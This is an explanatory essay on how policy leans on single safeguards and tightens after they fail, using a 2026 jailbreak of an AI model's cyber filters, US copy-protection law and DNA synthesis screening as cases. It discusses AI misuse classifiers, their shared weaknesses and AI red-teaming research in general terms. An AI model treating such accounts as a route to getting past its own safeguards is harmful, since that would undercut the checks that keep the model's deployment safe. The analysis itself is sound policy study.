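# Reliance on a Single Safeguard, and How Policy Escalates After It Fails

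## What a load-bearing safeguard is

Governments and companies often allow a risky product, service or line of research because one protective measure seems to keep it safe. If somebody gets past that measure, the permission comes into doubt. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with filters to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Three days later, after a report that researchers had got past the filters, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 from all users, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

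A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a harmful use or event, such as the filters or the lock on a pharmacist's cabinet. A control point is a place in a chain of steps where one check can stop many harmful attempts, such as the gate that every airline passenger must walk through. A bypass is any way of getting the forbidden result despite the safeguard, whether by breaking it or going around it. A bypass of an AI model's safeguards through the model's inputs is usually called a jailbreak.

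A wall is load-bearing if the floor above would collapse without it. Similarly, a safeguard is load-bearing if its failure would remove most of the justification for allowing an activity. The test is whether the authorities, or the company itself, would still allow the activity without the safeguard. Shops would still sell films without the copyright notice at the start, so the notice is not load-bearing. Prescription checks are load-bearing for opioid sales, because a pharmacy that could no longer make them would have to stop selling opioids.

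Anthropic came close to running this test in public. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. At launch, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everybody and Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Removing the cyber safeguards narrowed the release but didn't prevent it, so the answer to the test can be a matter of degree.

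Whether a safeguard is load-bearing also depends on how much the permission for an activity rests on it, which is different from how much harm it prevents. A weak check can be a major reason an activity is allowed if the public believes in it, while an excellent one may matter little to that permission if the activity was never very dangerous. After a bypass, the permission may collapse even though the danger has barely grown, or survive even though the danger has grown a lot.

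In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) applied the builders' term to AI, warning that safeguards against misuse "might soon become load bearing for safe deployment". OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their coming models might cross the companies' own thresholds for high risk. While a model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm, its developer can cite that weakness to argue that deployment is safe, and the safeguards are extra protection. Once tests show that the model could help, the developer can no longer make that argument and has to show that the safeguards work.

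### Why reliance gathers at one point

People rarely plan to make a whole activity depend on one check, but they end up doing so because it costs less. Where a handful of firms handle most of the orders, a check at those firms covers most of the customers, and nobody has to inspect thousands of laboratories or homes. Similarly, a company that runs an AI model on its own service receives every request, so it can put a classifier (a smaller AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous) between the model and all of its users. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, give up this control point. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can then download the model and modify it without the developer's oversight.

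A single check is also easy to explain. "We screen every order" fits into a press release or a minister's answer in parliament. A dozen partial measures that each catch some of what the others miss may protect people better, but they are much harder to describe.

Above all, a check lets the activity continue. A filter seems mild compared with the usual alternatives, which are often a ban or access for a chosen few. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that users in those cases still got an answer, from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some of these interventions were false positives, triggered by harmless requests. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model whatever their purpose, so the safeguards restricted biologists far more than novelists.

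The saving and the danger have the same source. A check that covers every user is one whose bypass may work for every user.

AI developers have written this kind of dependence into their own rules. Many publish safety frameworks built on if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has some dangerous ability, the developer will add specified protections or hold the model back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares about a dozen of these frameworks. Amazon promises not to deploy a model publicly once it passes a critical threshold, unless appropriate mitigations are in place. Meta commits to not releasing a model that it rates as high risk. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards and security reach a set standard.

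Under such a promise, if tests find the dangerous ability or fail to rule it out, the developer cannot release the model until it has built safeguards that it considers strong enough. Those safeguards are then the reason the model is on sale. Something like this happened in 2025, when, as Bengio and colleagues recount, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Fable 5 followed the same path. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first model in Fable 5's class only to a limited group of defenders, and said that it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. In June Anthropic said the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

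If strong safeguards are the condition of release, any reported bypass suggests that the condition may no longer hold. But the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, whereas aviation and nuclear power do. So a developer and a government can look at the same bypass and disagree in good faith about whether the safeguards are still strong enough.

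### Layers and shared weaknesses

Defence in depth is an old engineering practice of using several safeguards so that one failure does not by itself lead to harm. A nuclear power station has physical barriers, backup systems and emergency plans, and if one fire suppression system fails, another is in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares this to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infections although none of them is fully effective alone. For AI, the layers include the model's training, filters during use and monitoring after release. Some safeguards don't involve the model at all, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack.

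Layered safeguards are usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, an image from the British psychologist James Reason. Each slice is a safeguard, and each hole is a condition in which that safeguard fails. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) contrast this layered approach with an older hope in AI safety of finding a single extremely dependable technique. They prefer layering because they doubt that any one technique can protect well enough against a catastrophic risk.

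The picture can hide a flaw that runs through all the slices. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. If every layer fails in exactly the same conditions, the extra layers add no protection. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and seven general ways such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are common to several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical and does not show how often the failures would coincide in practice.

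Software researchers have measured something close to this. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program independently so that they will be less likely to all make the same mistake. When the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested this approach, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews repeats of the experiment with code written by AI. In one of them, Nogueira and colleagues used programs written by twelve models for 224 problems, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The review also cites a finding that different models' errors become more alike as the models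 become more capable. These results concern programs and models in general, so the figures should not be applied to safeguards. But similar training plausibly leads to shared errors in safeguards too, since a classifier that guards an AI model is itself an AI model, often from the same company.

Layers can also depend on one another in more ordinary ways. Clymer and colleagues describe six protections that a developer might combine: training the model to refuse, identity checks on customers, classifiers on inputs and outputs, bans for repeat offenders, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and rapid repairs. But the bans follow from suspicious requests, so if the classifiers miss a dangerous request, the ban may never come. Several safeguards that look minor one at a time can be load-bearing together. A fair counterfactual test therefore removes the part they share, here the ability to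 recognise a dangerous request, and checks how much protection is left.

### Safety cases

Developers want to find such dependencies before attackers do. One tool for this is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers typically prepare one before a major decision, and the practice is common in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Instead of complying with a regulator's checklist of what makes a system safe, the operator has to make the argument itself, and others can challenge it.

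Safety cases are largely a product of accidents. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in the north of England, burned for several hours. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and an inspectorate for the industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the same industry. Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces their wider adoption for major hazards to the chemical accidents at Flixborough in England in 1974 and Seveso in Italy in 1976. It links the later spread of safety cases to other countries and industries to events such as the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

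On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked on to a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the inquiry, describes the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturers had taken four years to write it, without help from the people who flew and serviced the aircraft. It left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment concerned. The crew's lives therefore depended on fuel never reaching the pipe, which made the fuel system's seals and joints a load-bearing safeguard, though nobody had identified them as one.

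Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", but he still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted them to be short, written in-house with a major role for front-line staff, and aimed at showing that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues similarly worry that most AI safety cases so far are written to justify releasing a finished model, with little attention to the decisions that shaped it.

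### Escalation and overreach

Escalation means tightening rules after a failure, as Britain did after Windscale. It can involve wider coverage, legal penalties, withdrawal of access or an outright ban. The word does not imply that the response was a mistake, and few people would now call a nuclear inspectorate an overreaction. A bypass is new evidence and may show that a safeguard was weaker than those who relied on it believed. If so, permission granted on the old belief should be reconsidered. Clymer and colleagues plan for this from the start. The developer in their example repairs safeguards as new attacks emerge and, in an extreme case, restricts access before the estimated risk passes the agreed limit.

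Overreach is escalation whose costs exceed the harm it can reasonably be expected to prevent. Anyone who alleges it has to show it for the case at hand. Stan (2026) reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic called the June 2026 order disproportionate, but a company that has just lost its main product would probably say so either way. Hindsight is not much better as a guide, because a restriction that prevented nothing may have been sensible on the evidence available at the time. British safety law deals with a similar problem by requiring firms to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be disproportionate to the benefit. A cost slightly above the benefit does not meet that test, so the rule favours caution in doubtful cases.

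Four questions allow a comparison between cases as unlike as a copied film and a jailbroken AI model:

1. What did the bypass expose? The measure is what people gained that they could not already get. A narrow jailbreak opens a few tasks and a universal one opens a whole class of them, but even a wide opening exposes little if other tools already do the same job.
2. What did the response cost? The bill includes lost access, false positives, and research or trade that stops. Much of it falls on people who had nothing to do with the bypass.
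3. What harm could the response prevent? It can prevent only harm that would have come by the route it closes. If the secret is already out, or another route stays open, a severe measure may achieve very little.
4. Could the government or company undo it? The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, less than three weeks after imposing them, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A statute or a new agency is usually much harder to remove.

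The last question matters most when the evidence is thin. A restriction that officials can lift within weeks may be worth imposing on a suspicion, because it gives them time to find out what the bypass exposed. A permanent restriction needs much better answers to the other three questions. But waiting for good evidence is also risky when the bypass might lead to permanent harm.

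## Copy protection and the laws against bypassing it

Copy protection is technology that stops customers from opening or copying a film, song, book or program in ways the seller has not allowed. Legislators expected it to fail. In December 1996, governments meeting at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents, adopted two treaties that require countries to provide legal remedies against people who bypass copy protection. The United States implemented the treaties in October 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), whose section 1201 makes bypassing illegal. A program that unlocked DVDs appeared on the internet in October 1999.

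The law firm Stoel Rives, in *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, attributes the act mainly to computers and the internet, which let people make and distribute accurate copies easily. Many publishers wanted technical locks in response. If those locks had been strong, there would have been little need for a law against breaking them, so Congress was in effect adding a legal barrier to back up a technical one it did not fully trust.

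### Why one bypass opens every copy

Most copy protection relies on encryption. The seller scrambles a film and gives the key only to approved players, whose makers agree to limit what customers can do with the film. Encryption normally keeps a message from outsiders, but here it must let customers watch the film without getting the key, even though they have the player that uses the key at home.

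Copy protection that stops most people is not enough, because only one person has to break it. That person can share an unlocked copy of a film or publish a program that opens every disc with the same protection. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by the Microsoft engineers Biddle, England, Peinado and Willman, assumes that a few users will always obtain any popular work in a form they can copy, that people copy what interests them, and that fast networks connect these people. It concludes that sellers would have to compete with free copies, and that stronger protection could make the legal product less attractive than the illegal one.

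Copy protection is also difficult to repair, because a film studio cannot change the discs it has already sold. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers, by contrast, can change a filter overnight.

### What section 1201 forbids

The law distinguishes access controls, which determine who can open a work, from copy controls, which stop people reproducing it. Bypassing an access control is illegal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives the examples of decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device and getting around the password on a music streaming service. Bypassing a copy control is legal in itself, although what the person does next may infringe copyright. Supplying tools to bypass either kind of control is also illegal. For copy controls, the ban covers products designed and marketed mainly for breaking the protection, according to the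 Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group.

The ban on supplying tools applied at once, but Congress delayed the ban on the act of bypassing for two years, until October 2000 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 12*).

Bypassing a lock can violate section 1201 even when the use of the work is lawful. American law allows "fair use", such as quoting a work to criticise or teach it. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, a report from New York University's Engelberg Center, compares two people who unlock a DVD. A bootlegger who sells copies has broken the law twice, once by copying and once by bypassing the lock. A professor who shows short clips to a film class has not infringed copyright but may still have violated section 1201. The section has permanent exceptions for some activities, including reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, but no general exception for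 fair use.

The government can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on bypassing copy protection, but not from the ban on supplying the tools. A teacher may therefore be allowed to unlock a disc even though no one is allowed to sell the teacher the software to do it.

### The DVD cases

The film studios were wary of selling perfect digital copies of their films, so they wanted a lock before releasing them on DVD. When the unlocking program appeared in 1999, the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly* posted it on its website. In January 2000, eight studios sued the magazine's publisher, Eric Corley, and others in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*. The ban on bypassing had not yet taken effect, so the studios relied on the ban on supplying tools.

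Corley's side argued that people needed the program to watch their own discs on computers running Linux, a free operating system that had no approved player. In August 2000 the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ruled for the studios and ordered Corley to stop posting the program or knowingly linking to sites that offered it. Kaplan also rejected the argument that an order was pointless because the program was already widely available online. Accepting that argument would have rewarded people for spreading an illegal tool quickly.

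Corley lost the appeal, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in November 2001. The appeals court agreed that computer code is speech, but held that the government could restrict what the code does. It also held that fair use does not entitle people to copy a work by their preferred method or in its original quality, so a critic could film the screen instead. Norway then had no equivalent of section 1201, and its courts acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, the teenager who had first published the program, because people were entitled to open discs they had bought.

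The rulings helped keep such tools out of American shops, though the program stayed on the internet. The company 321 Studios closed in 2004 after courts stopped it from selling DVD-copying software, and in 2009 a judge blocked a similar product from RealNetworks, a large software firm.

Meanwhile, Americans bought more and more DVDs until the middle of the decade. The studios had treated the lock as a condition of releasing films, but they kept releasing them after it failed. Perhaps they had never needed the lock. Or the law may have taken over part of its job, since a customer who wanted to copy a disc had to look for an illegal program. The sales figures cannot show which explanation is right, because section 1201 was in force the whole time.

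### Research papers, televisions and hidden software

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group, invited the public to try to defeat the technologies it was considering for protecting music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues defeated several of them. They gave up any claim to the prize money so that they could publish. In April 2001 a recording industry executive warned them by letter that presenting their paper could expose them to legal action under the DMCA, and they withdrew it from a conference.

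The researchers then sued for the right to publish. The industry replied that it had never intended to sue them, and they presented the paper that August. A judge later dismissed their suit without ruling on whether the paper had been legal. The threat delayed the paper by about four months and caused a good deal of worry. It is hard to see what harm it could have prevented, since the technologies were still candidates and the industry had asked people to test them.

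For rights holders, Section 1201 also had a gap, because a device that simply ignores a lock may not be bypassing anything. In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings introduced the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act, which would have required nearly all digital devices and software that handle copyrighted works to include approved copy protection. Disney supported the idea, much of the computer industry fought it, and the bill never came to a vote.

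A narrower mandate got further. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, required new digital television receivers to obey a "broadcast flag", a marker in the signal that would restrict what viewers could do with a recording. Supporters warned that without it, studios would move their best programmes from free television to cable and satellite. In May 2005, in *American Library Association v. FCC*, an appeals court struck down the requirement less than two months before it was due to take effect. The court held that Congress had given the FCC power over broadcasts, but not over what a device does after receiving one. American stations finished the switch to digital television in 2009 without the flag, so digital broadcasting evidently did not depend on it.

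Record companies also tried to add copy protection to music CDs, which originally had none. In October 2005 the security researcher Mark Russinovich reported that some discs from Sony BMG, one of the largest record companies, installed hidden software on customers' computers. Other malicious programs could exploit the way it hid itself. Sony BMG recalled millions of discs and settled several lawsuits. In a 2007 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, the company agreed to pay customers up to $150 each for damage to their computers.

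In this case the safeguard itself harmed people who had paid for the album, but not those who had downloaded it illegally. The law also delayed the warning. According to *Unintended Consequences*, a report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes section 1201, the Princeton researcher J. Alex Halderman had found security flaws in the discs' software but waited several weeks to disclose them while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA.

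The next public failure involved HD DVD and Blu-ray, the formats meant to replace DVD. In early 2007 somebody published a key to their protection, a short string of digits and letters. The consortium behind the protection sent legal notices demanding that websites remove the key. When the news-sharing site Digg complied on 1 May, its users posted the key faster than staff could delete it, and Digg gave up the same day. The key soon appeared on hundreds of thousands of web pages and on T-shirts.

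The designers of the newer discs had learned from DVD and built in a way to change keys on future releases. The consortium changed the key, and others soon published the new one. Even so, the change made the old key useless for new films, while the takedown notices had mostly publicized it.

### Music gives up its locks

The retreat from copy protection began with music. In February 2007 Steve Jobs, then chief executive of Apple, published an open letter, *Thoughts on Music*. Jobs wrote that online stores had sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs in 2006, while record companies had sold more than 20 billion songs on unprotected CDs. Anyone could make an unlocked copy from a CD, so the locks on downloads restricted paying customers while leaving the larger route to piracy open.

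EMI, the smallest of the four major record companies, agreed to sell unprotected songs through Apple that spring. The other three followed, and by early 2008 all four were selling unprotected songs through Amazon. In January 2009 Apple announced that it would drop protection from its whole music catalogue. Piracy was only part of the reason. Apple's copy protection tied customers to the iPod, which gave Apple a strong bargaining position with the record companies. Unprotected files let rival shops sell to iPod owners. Apple also agreed to let the companies charge more for popular songs.

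The companies dropped copy protection at different times, so the economist Laurina Zhang could treat the change as a natural experiment. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018) tracks the sales of nearly 6,000 albums by more than 600 artists, comparing albums from companies that had dropped protection with albums from companies that had not yet done so. Removing protection raised digital sales by about 10% on average. Sales of less popular albums rose by about 30%, while those of the best sellers did not rise. Zhang argues that sharing helps people discover obscure music, whereas everybody has already heard of the hits.

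This is good evidence that the locks were not protecting download sales, and that dropping them probably helped. The size of the effect is less certain, because some of the unprotected files also had better sound or a different price, and the companies chose when to switch. The evidence is also of little use for judging films, which people tend to watch once. Subscription music services kept their locks because without them a customer could pay for one month, download everything and cancel.

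### The three-yearly exemptions

Companies could remove the locks from their own products, but the law still banned bypassing other companies' locks. Congress allowed for exemptions for people with a lawful reason to bypass one. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses of certain kinds of work, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) repeats Congress's description of the process as a "fail-safe". Applicants have to show that the ban will more likely than not hamper lawful uses over the next three years. Officials consider the effects on teaching, research, criticism and preservation, as well as on the market for the works.

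The exemptions now allow people to unlock phones to change networks, repair tractors, preserve abandoned video games and, since 2024, fix the software in commercial kitchen equipment. Few of these activities have anything to do with piracy. Because software is subject to copyright and manufacturers put it in almost everything, a law written for films and music also covers machines such as tractors.

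Every exemption expires after three years unless somebody petitions to renew it. Since the 2018 round the Copyright Office has presumed in favour of renewal, and Weinberg reports that many opponents have stopped contesting renewals as a result. But nobody petitioned to renew a 2021 exemption that let disabled players bypass locks on video games to use other controllers. It lapsed in 2024, even though the Office had urged Congress to make it permanent.

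The process also takes a lot of work for the people who use it. Weinberg counted 96 participants in the 2024 round, including individuals, companies, universities and charities, who together submitted more than 1,000 pages. By 2021, one exemption, for film clips in documentaries and parodies, had drawn over 1,200 pages of comments on behalf of more than 70 organisations, companies and individuals. Most participants had no financial stake in the result and were asking for permission to do things that copyright law already allowed.

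### The request for AI research

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. They wanted to test whether generative models produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing material, and said section 1201 deterred them because the work could involve bypassing safeguards such as account checks. Opponents replied that the exemption's wording was broad enough to damage all software markets and could even cover Blu-ray players. They also said the researchers had not explained which protections they would need to bypass, and that it was too early to make rules for such a new technology.

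The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 did not apply to most of the proposed research but that certain prompts might violate it. It also believed academics who said the law had a "chilling effect" on their work.

The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that the research mattered but found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption would not have helped, because a company can close a researcher's account whatever copyright law says. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, as saying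 that the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy". *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (Ritti, 2024) reports that the Office called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies".

Some who wanted legal protection were fairly pleased. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security research, had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that AI research techniques do not violate section 1201. It took the Office's reasons for refusing the exemption as that confirmation, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. This reading seems right, but a court could still read the statute differently, and researchers remain exposed to account bans and to claims under other laws. Reporting channels agreed with the developers could do more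 to prevent bans than any copyright exemption.

### Where the next round stands

The tenth round is now under way, and any exemptions it produces will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026, after reviewing 43 renewal petitions, the Register announced that it intended to renew every existing exemption but one, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the exemptions put forward. NTIA used the security research exemption as its model for the AI exemption it supported in 2024.

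The exception is medical device repair, where opponents objected strongly enough that supporters will have to make their case again. Manufacturers have also fought this exemption in court. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by two industry groups and held that using the software for repairs is fair use.

The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions, together with the contested one, into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March.

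Some requests concern the law's original subject. When the anime service Funimation closed in 2024, people who had bought discs that came with a digital copy lost access to that copy. They still own the discs but cannot legally unlock them to make a replacement. Van der Sar's *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* describes a petition to let owners make one replacement for personal use, of no better quality than the copy they were promised. They would have to destroy the replacement if they sold the disc. The Register has repeatedly declined to recommend similar exemptions. Programs that unlock DVDs have been on the internet for 27 years, so the ban mainly stops people who care about obeying it.

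### The case for the law and the case against

Rights holders argue that copyright alone is too slow and too weak once copying is nearly free. By the time a studio has found and sued one infringer, thousands of others may have the film. Locks also let rights holders sell temporary access, such as a two-day rental or a monthly subscription, at a lower price than permanent ownership. A lock can support these businesses even if it can be broken, as long as breaking it is inconvenient and nobody can sell an easy tool for doing so. Rights holders say that the exceptions and the three-yearly review already provide for lawful uses, and that infringers would exploit broad exemptions meant for researchers. In 2024 film, music and news groups opposed letting universities share collections of works for data analysis, saying that it could lead to "a wide range of potentially infringing uses". The Copyright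 Office largely accepted the case for the law in a 2017 study, which recommended adding permanent exceptions but keeping the basic structure.

Critics reply that section 1201's ban on bypassing achieves very little. Weinberg looked for lawsuits filed between October 2021 and October 2024 that had a meaningful connection to the ban, and found 12. Five came from a single maker of expensive design software. All 12 also included ordinary copyright claims, so the rights holders could have sued without section 1201. Weinberg is an interested party, having asked for the exemption that lets owners of 3D printers use other companies' materials. *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the exemption was renewed unopposed in 2026. But the count of lawsuits is easy to check, and it is low for a law that requires so much effort from so many people.

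Rights holders could answer that a law which deters people will produce few lawsuits. A useless law would also produce few, so the number alone cannot decide the matter. The count also leaves out lawsuits based only on the ban on supplying tools, which Weinberg did not set out to assess. That ban kept DVD-copying software out of the shops, and it is the stronger part of the rights holders' case. The critics' case is strongest against the ban on bypassing protection, which penalises a professor or a farmer for unlocking something they have bought.

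One of Weinberg's proposals would make bypassing copy protection illegal only when it is connected to copyright infringement. The bootlegger would still be liable for both the bypassing and the infringement, but the professor, whose use doesn't infringe, would no longer need permission. Unless Congress makes a change like this, the ban will stay in place indefinitely, while every exemption from it expires after three years.

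## DNA synthesis screening and the move from voluntary to mandatory checks

Biologists can order DNA online. They send a company a sequence, the string of letters that describes a piece of DNA, and the company makes the molecule and mails it to them. Scientists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and study diseases. But some sequences come from dangerous viruses or carry the instructions for toxins, so many companies check orders before filling them, a practice called synthesis screening.

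Congress responded to weak copy protection by punishing people who got around it. With DNA synthesis, governments have mostly tried to get more companies to screen orders and more customers to buy from the companies that do. This effort has taken over twenty years, and screening was voluntary for most of that time.

### How a company checks an order

A company checks both the sequence and the customer. Software searches databases of known organisms for the closest match to the sequence, and compares the proteins the DNA could produce with known proteins. If the closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order and a human expert reviews it. The industry calls such stretches of DNA "sequences of concern".

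A laboratory developing a vaccine has good reasons to order part of a virus, so a flagged order only leads to more questions about the customer. Companies ask all customers who they are and where they work, and check their names against government lists of prohibited buyers. Anyone ordering a sequence of concern must also explain the planned use and show that it is legitimate, for example with a publication record or references. If doubts remain, the company should refuse the order and contact the FBI. Members of the main industry group keep their screening records for at least eight years, so investigators can trace an order long after delivery.

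The hardest part of screening is deciding which sequences are dangerous. Related organisms share many genes, so a harmless order can resemble a harmful one. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Companies therefore depend on lists of known threats and on expensive expert judgement. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey note in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) that the price of DNA has fallen steadily while the cost of following up flagged orders has not. Screening therefore accounts for a growing share of a company's spending on each order.

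Two non-profit projects offer free software to reduce this cost. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, publishes an open-source screening tool. SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), encrypts the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. This keeps customers' research secret and prevents anyone from using the system to extract the list.

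### Why synthetic DNA came to be called a chokepoint

In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made poliovirus without a sample of the virus, using published sequence data and DNA bought from a supplier. Virologists were not very surprised, since others had shown two decades earlier that DNA copied from the virus could produce it. Eckard Wimmer, one of the Stony Brook scientists, called the work a warning that terrorists could do the same.

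Until then, officials had tried to control dangerous viruses mainly by restricting who could keep samples. That protects less if people can make a virus from information, which is very hard to take back once it is public. The DNA itself, however, is a physical product that somebody has to make and deliver. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended focusing on the point at which a customer orders DNA and a company supplies it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe this as the key chokepoint, where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

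Some of the people who make this argument also pay for the work. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, assessed more than 200 other physical chokepoints and decided to increase its commitment to synthesis screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder's goals for 2030. It wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, 90% to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, and DNA to remain cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

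IBBIS has mapped more than 700 DNA providers worldwide, so the market is less narrow than the word "chokepoint" suggests. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of these providers. The share that screens is probably higher, since some may do so without advertising it. The paper attributes the low uptake, particularly in poorer countries, more to governments not yet having considered the issue than to active opposition. Some uncertainty about who screens may be useful, and Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave criminals unsure which providers would let an order through.

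Buyers are more concentrated than sellers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Providers in any country have to meet American conditions to sell to those customers, which gives the US government influence over foreign providers.

### The industry writes its own rules

In December 2004 Congress made the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox virus a crime, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included vaccinia, the related virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that they could commit this crime by filling an innocent order. In 2006 the federal advisory board recommended repealing the law.

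That June, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The reporter had taken scientists' advice to make the fragment as harmless as possible, and found that many companies did not always screen their orders. The story led to calls for regulation. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to reduce misuse and to lobby for sensible rules before anything bad happened. They agreed a procedure with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

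By 2009 companies disagreed about how much checking they could afford. A group of mainly German firms was finishing a code of conduct that required human experts to review doubtful matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper system that would compare orders with a preselected, continually updated list, without expert review. Critics argued that it would be less effective than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. In November 2009 the same two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol included expert review.

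Industries rarely settle on the more expensive of two voluntary standards, but DNA synthesis companies did. They probably feared that a disaster involving one firm's synthetic DNA would damage them all. A shared standard also made it harder for a competitor to win orders by checking less.

The US government published a draft of its own guidance eight days after the consortium was founded, and a final version in October 2010. It asked providers of double-stranded DNA to verify customers and to check orders for sequences from pathogens and toxins already under legal control. The guidance was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants. Some in the industry thought it set a lower standard than companies had already adopted. By 2015, most American providers were following it, according to a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre.

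### A condition on federal money

Officials began to review the guidance in 2018, the year Canadian scientists published the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The review stalled, restarted in 2020 and produced new guidance only in October 2023. The new guidance was still voluntary, but it covered RNA as well as DNA and reduced the length of sequence to be checked from 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, to 50. It also applied to laboratories, resellers and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, which let scientists make DNA in their own laboratories.

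In the same month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that listed synthetic DNA among the areas where AI might increase the danger. The order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) announced that federal agencies would require the scientists they funded to buy only from providers that followed it. The Venter Institute had suggested a similar condition in 2015, arguing that federally funded scientists made up a large part of the market.

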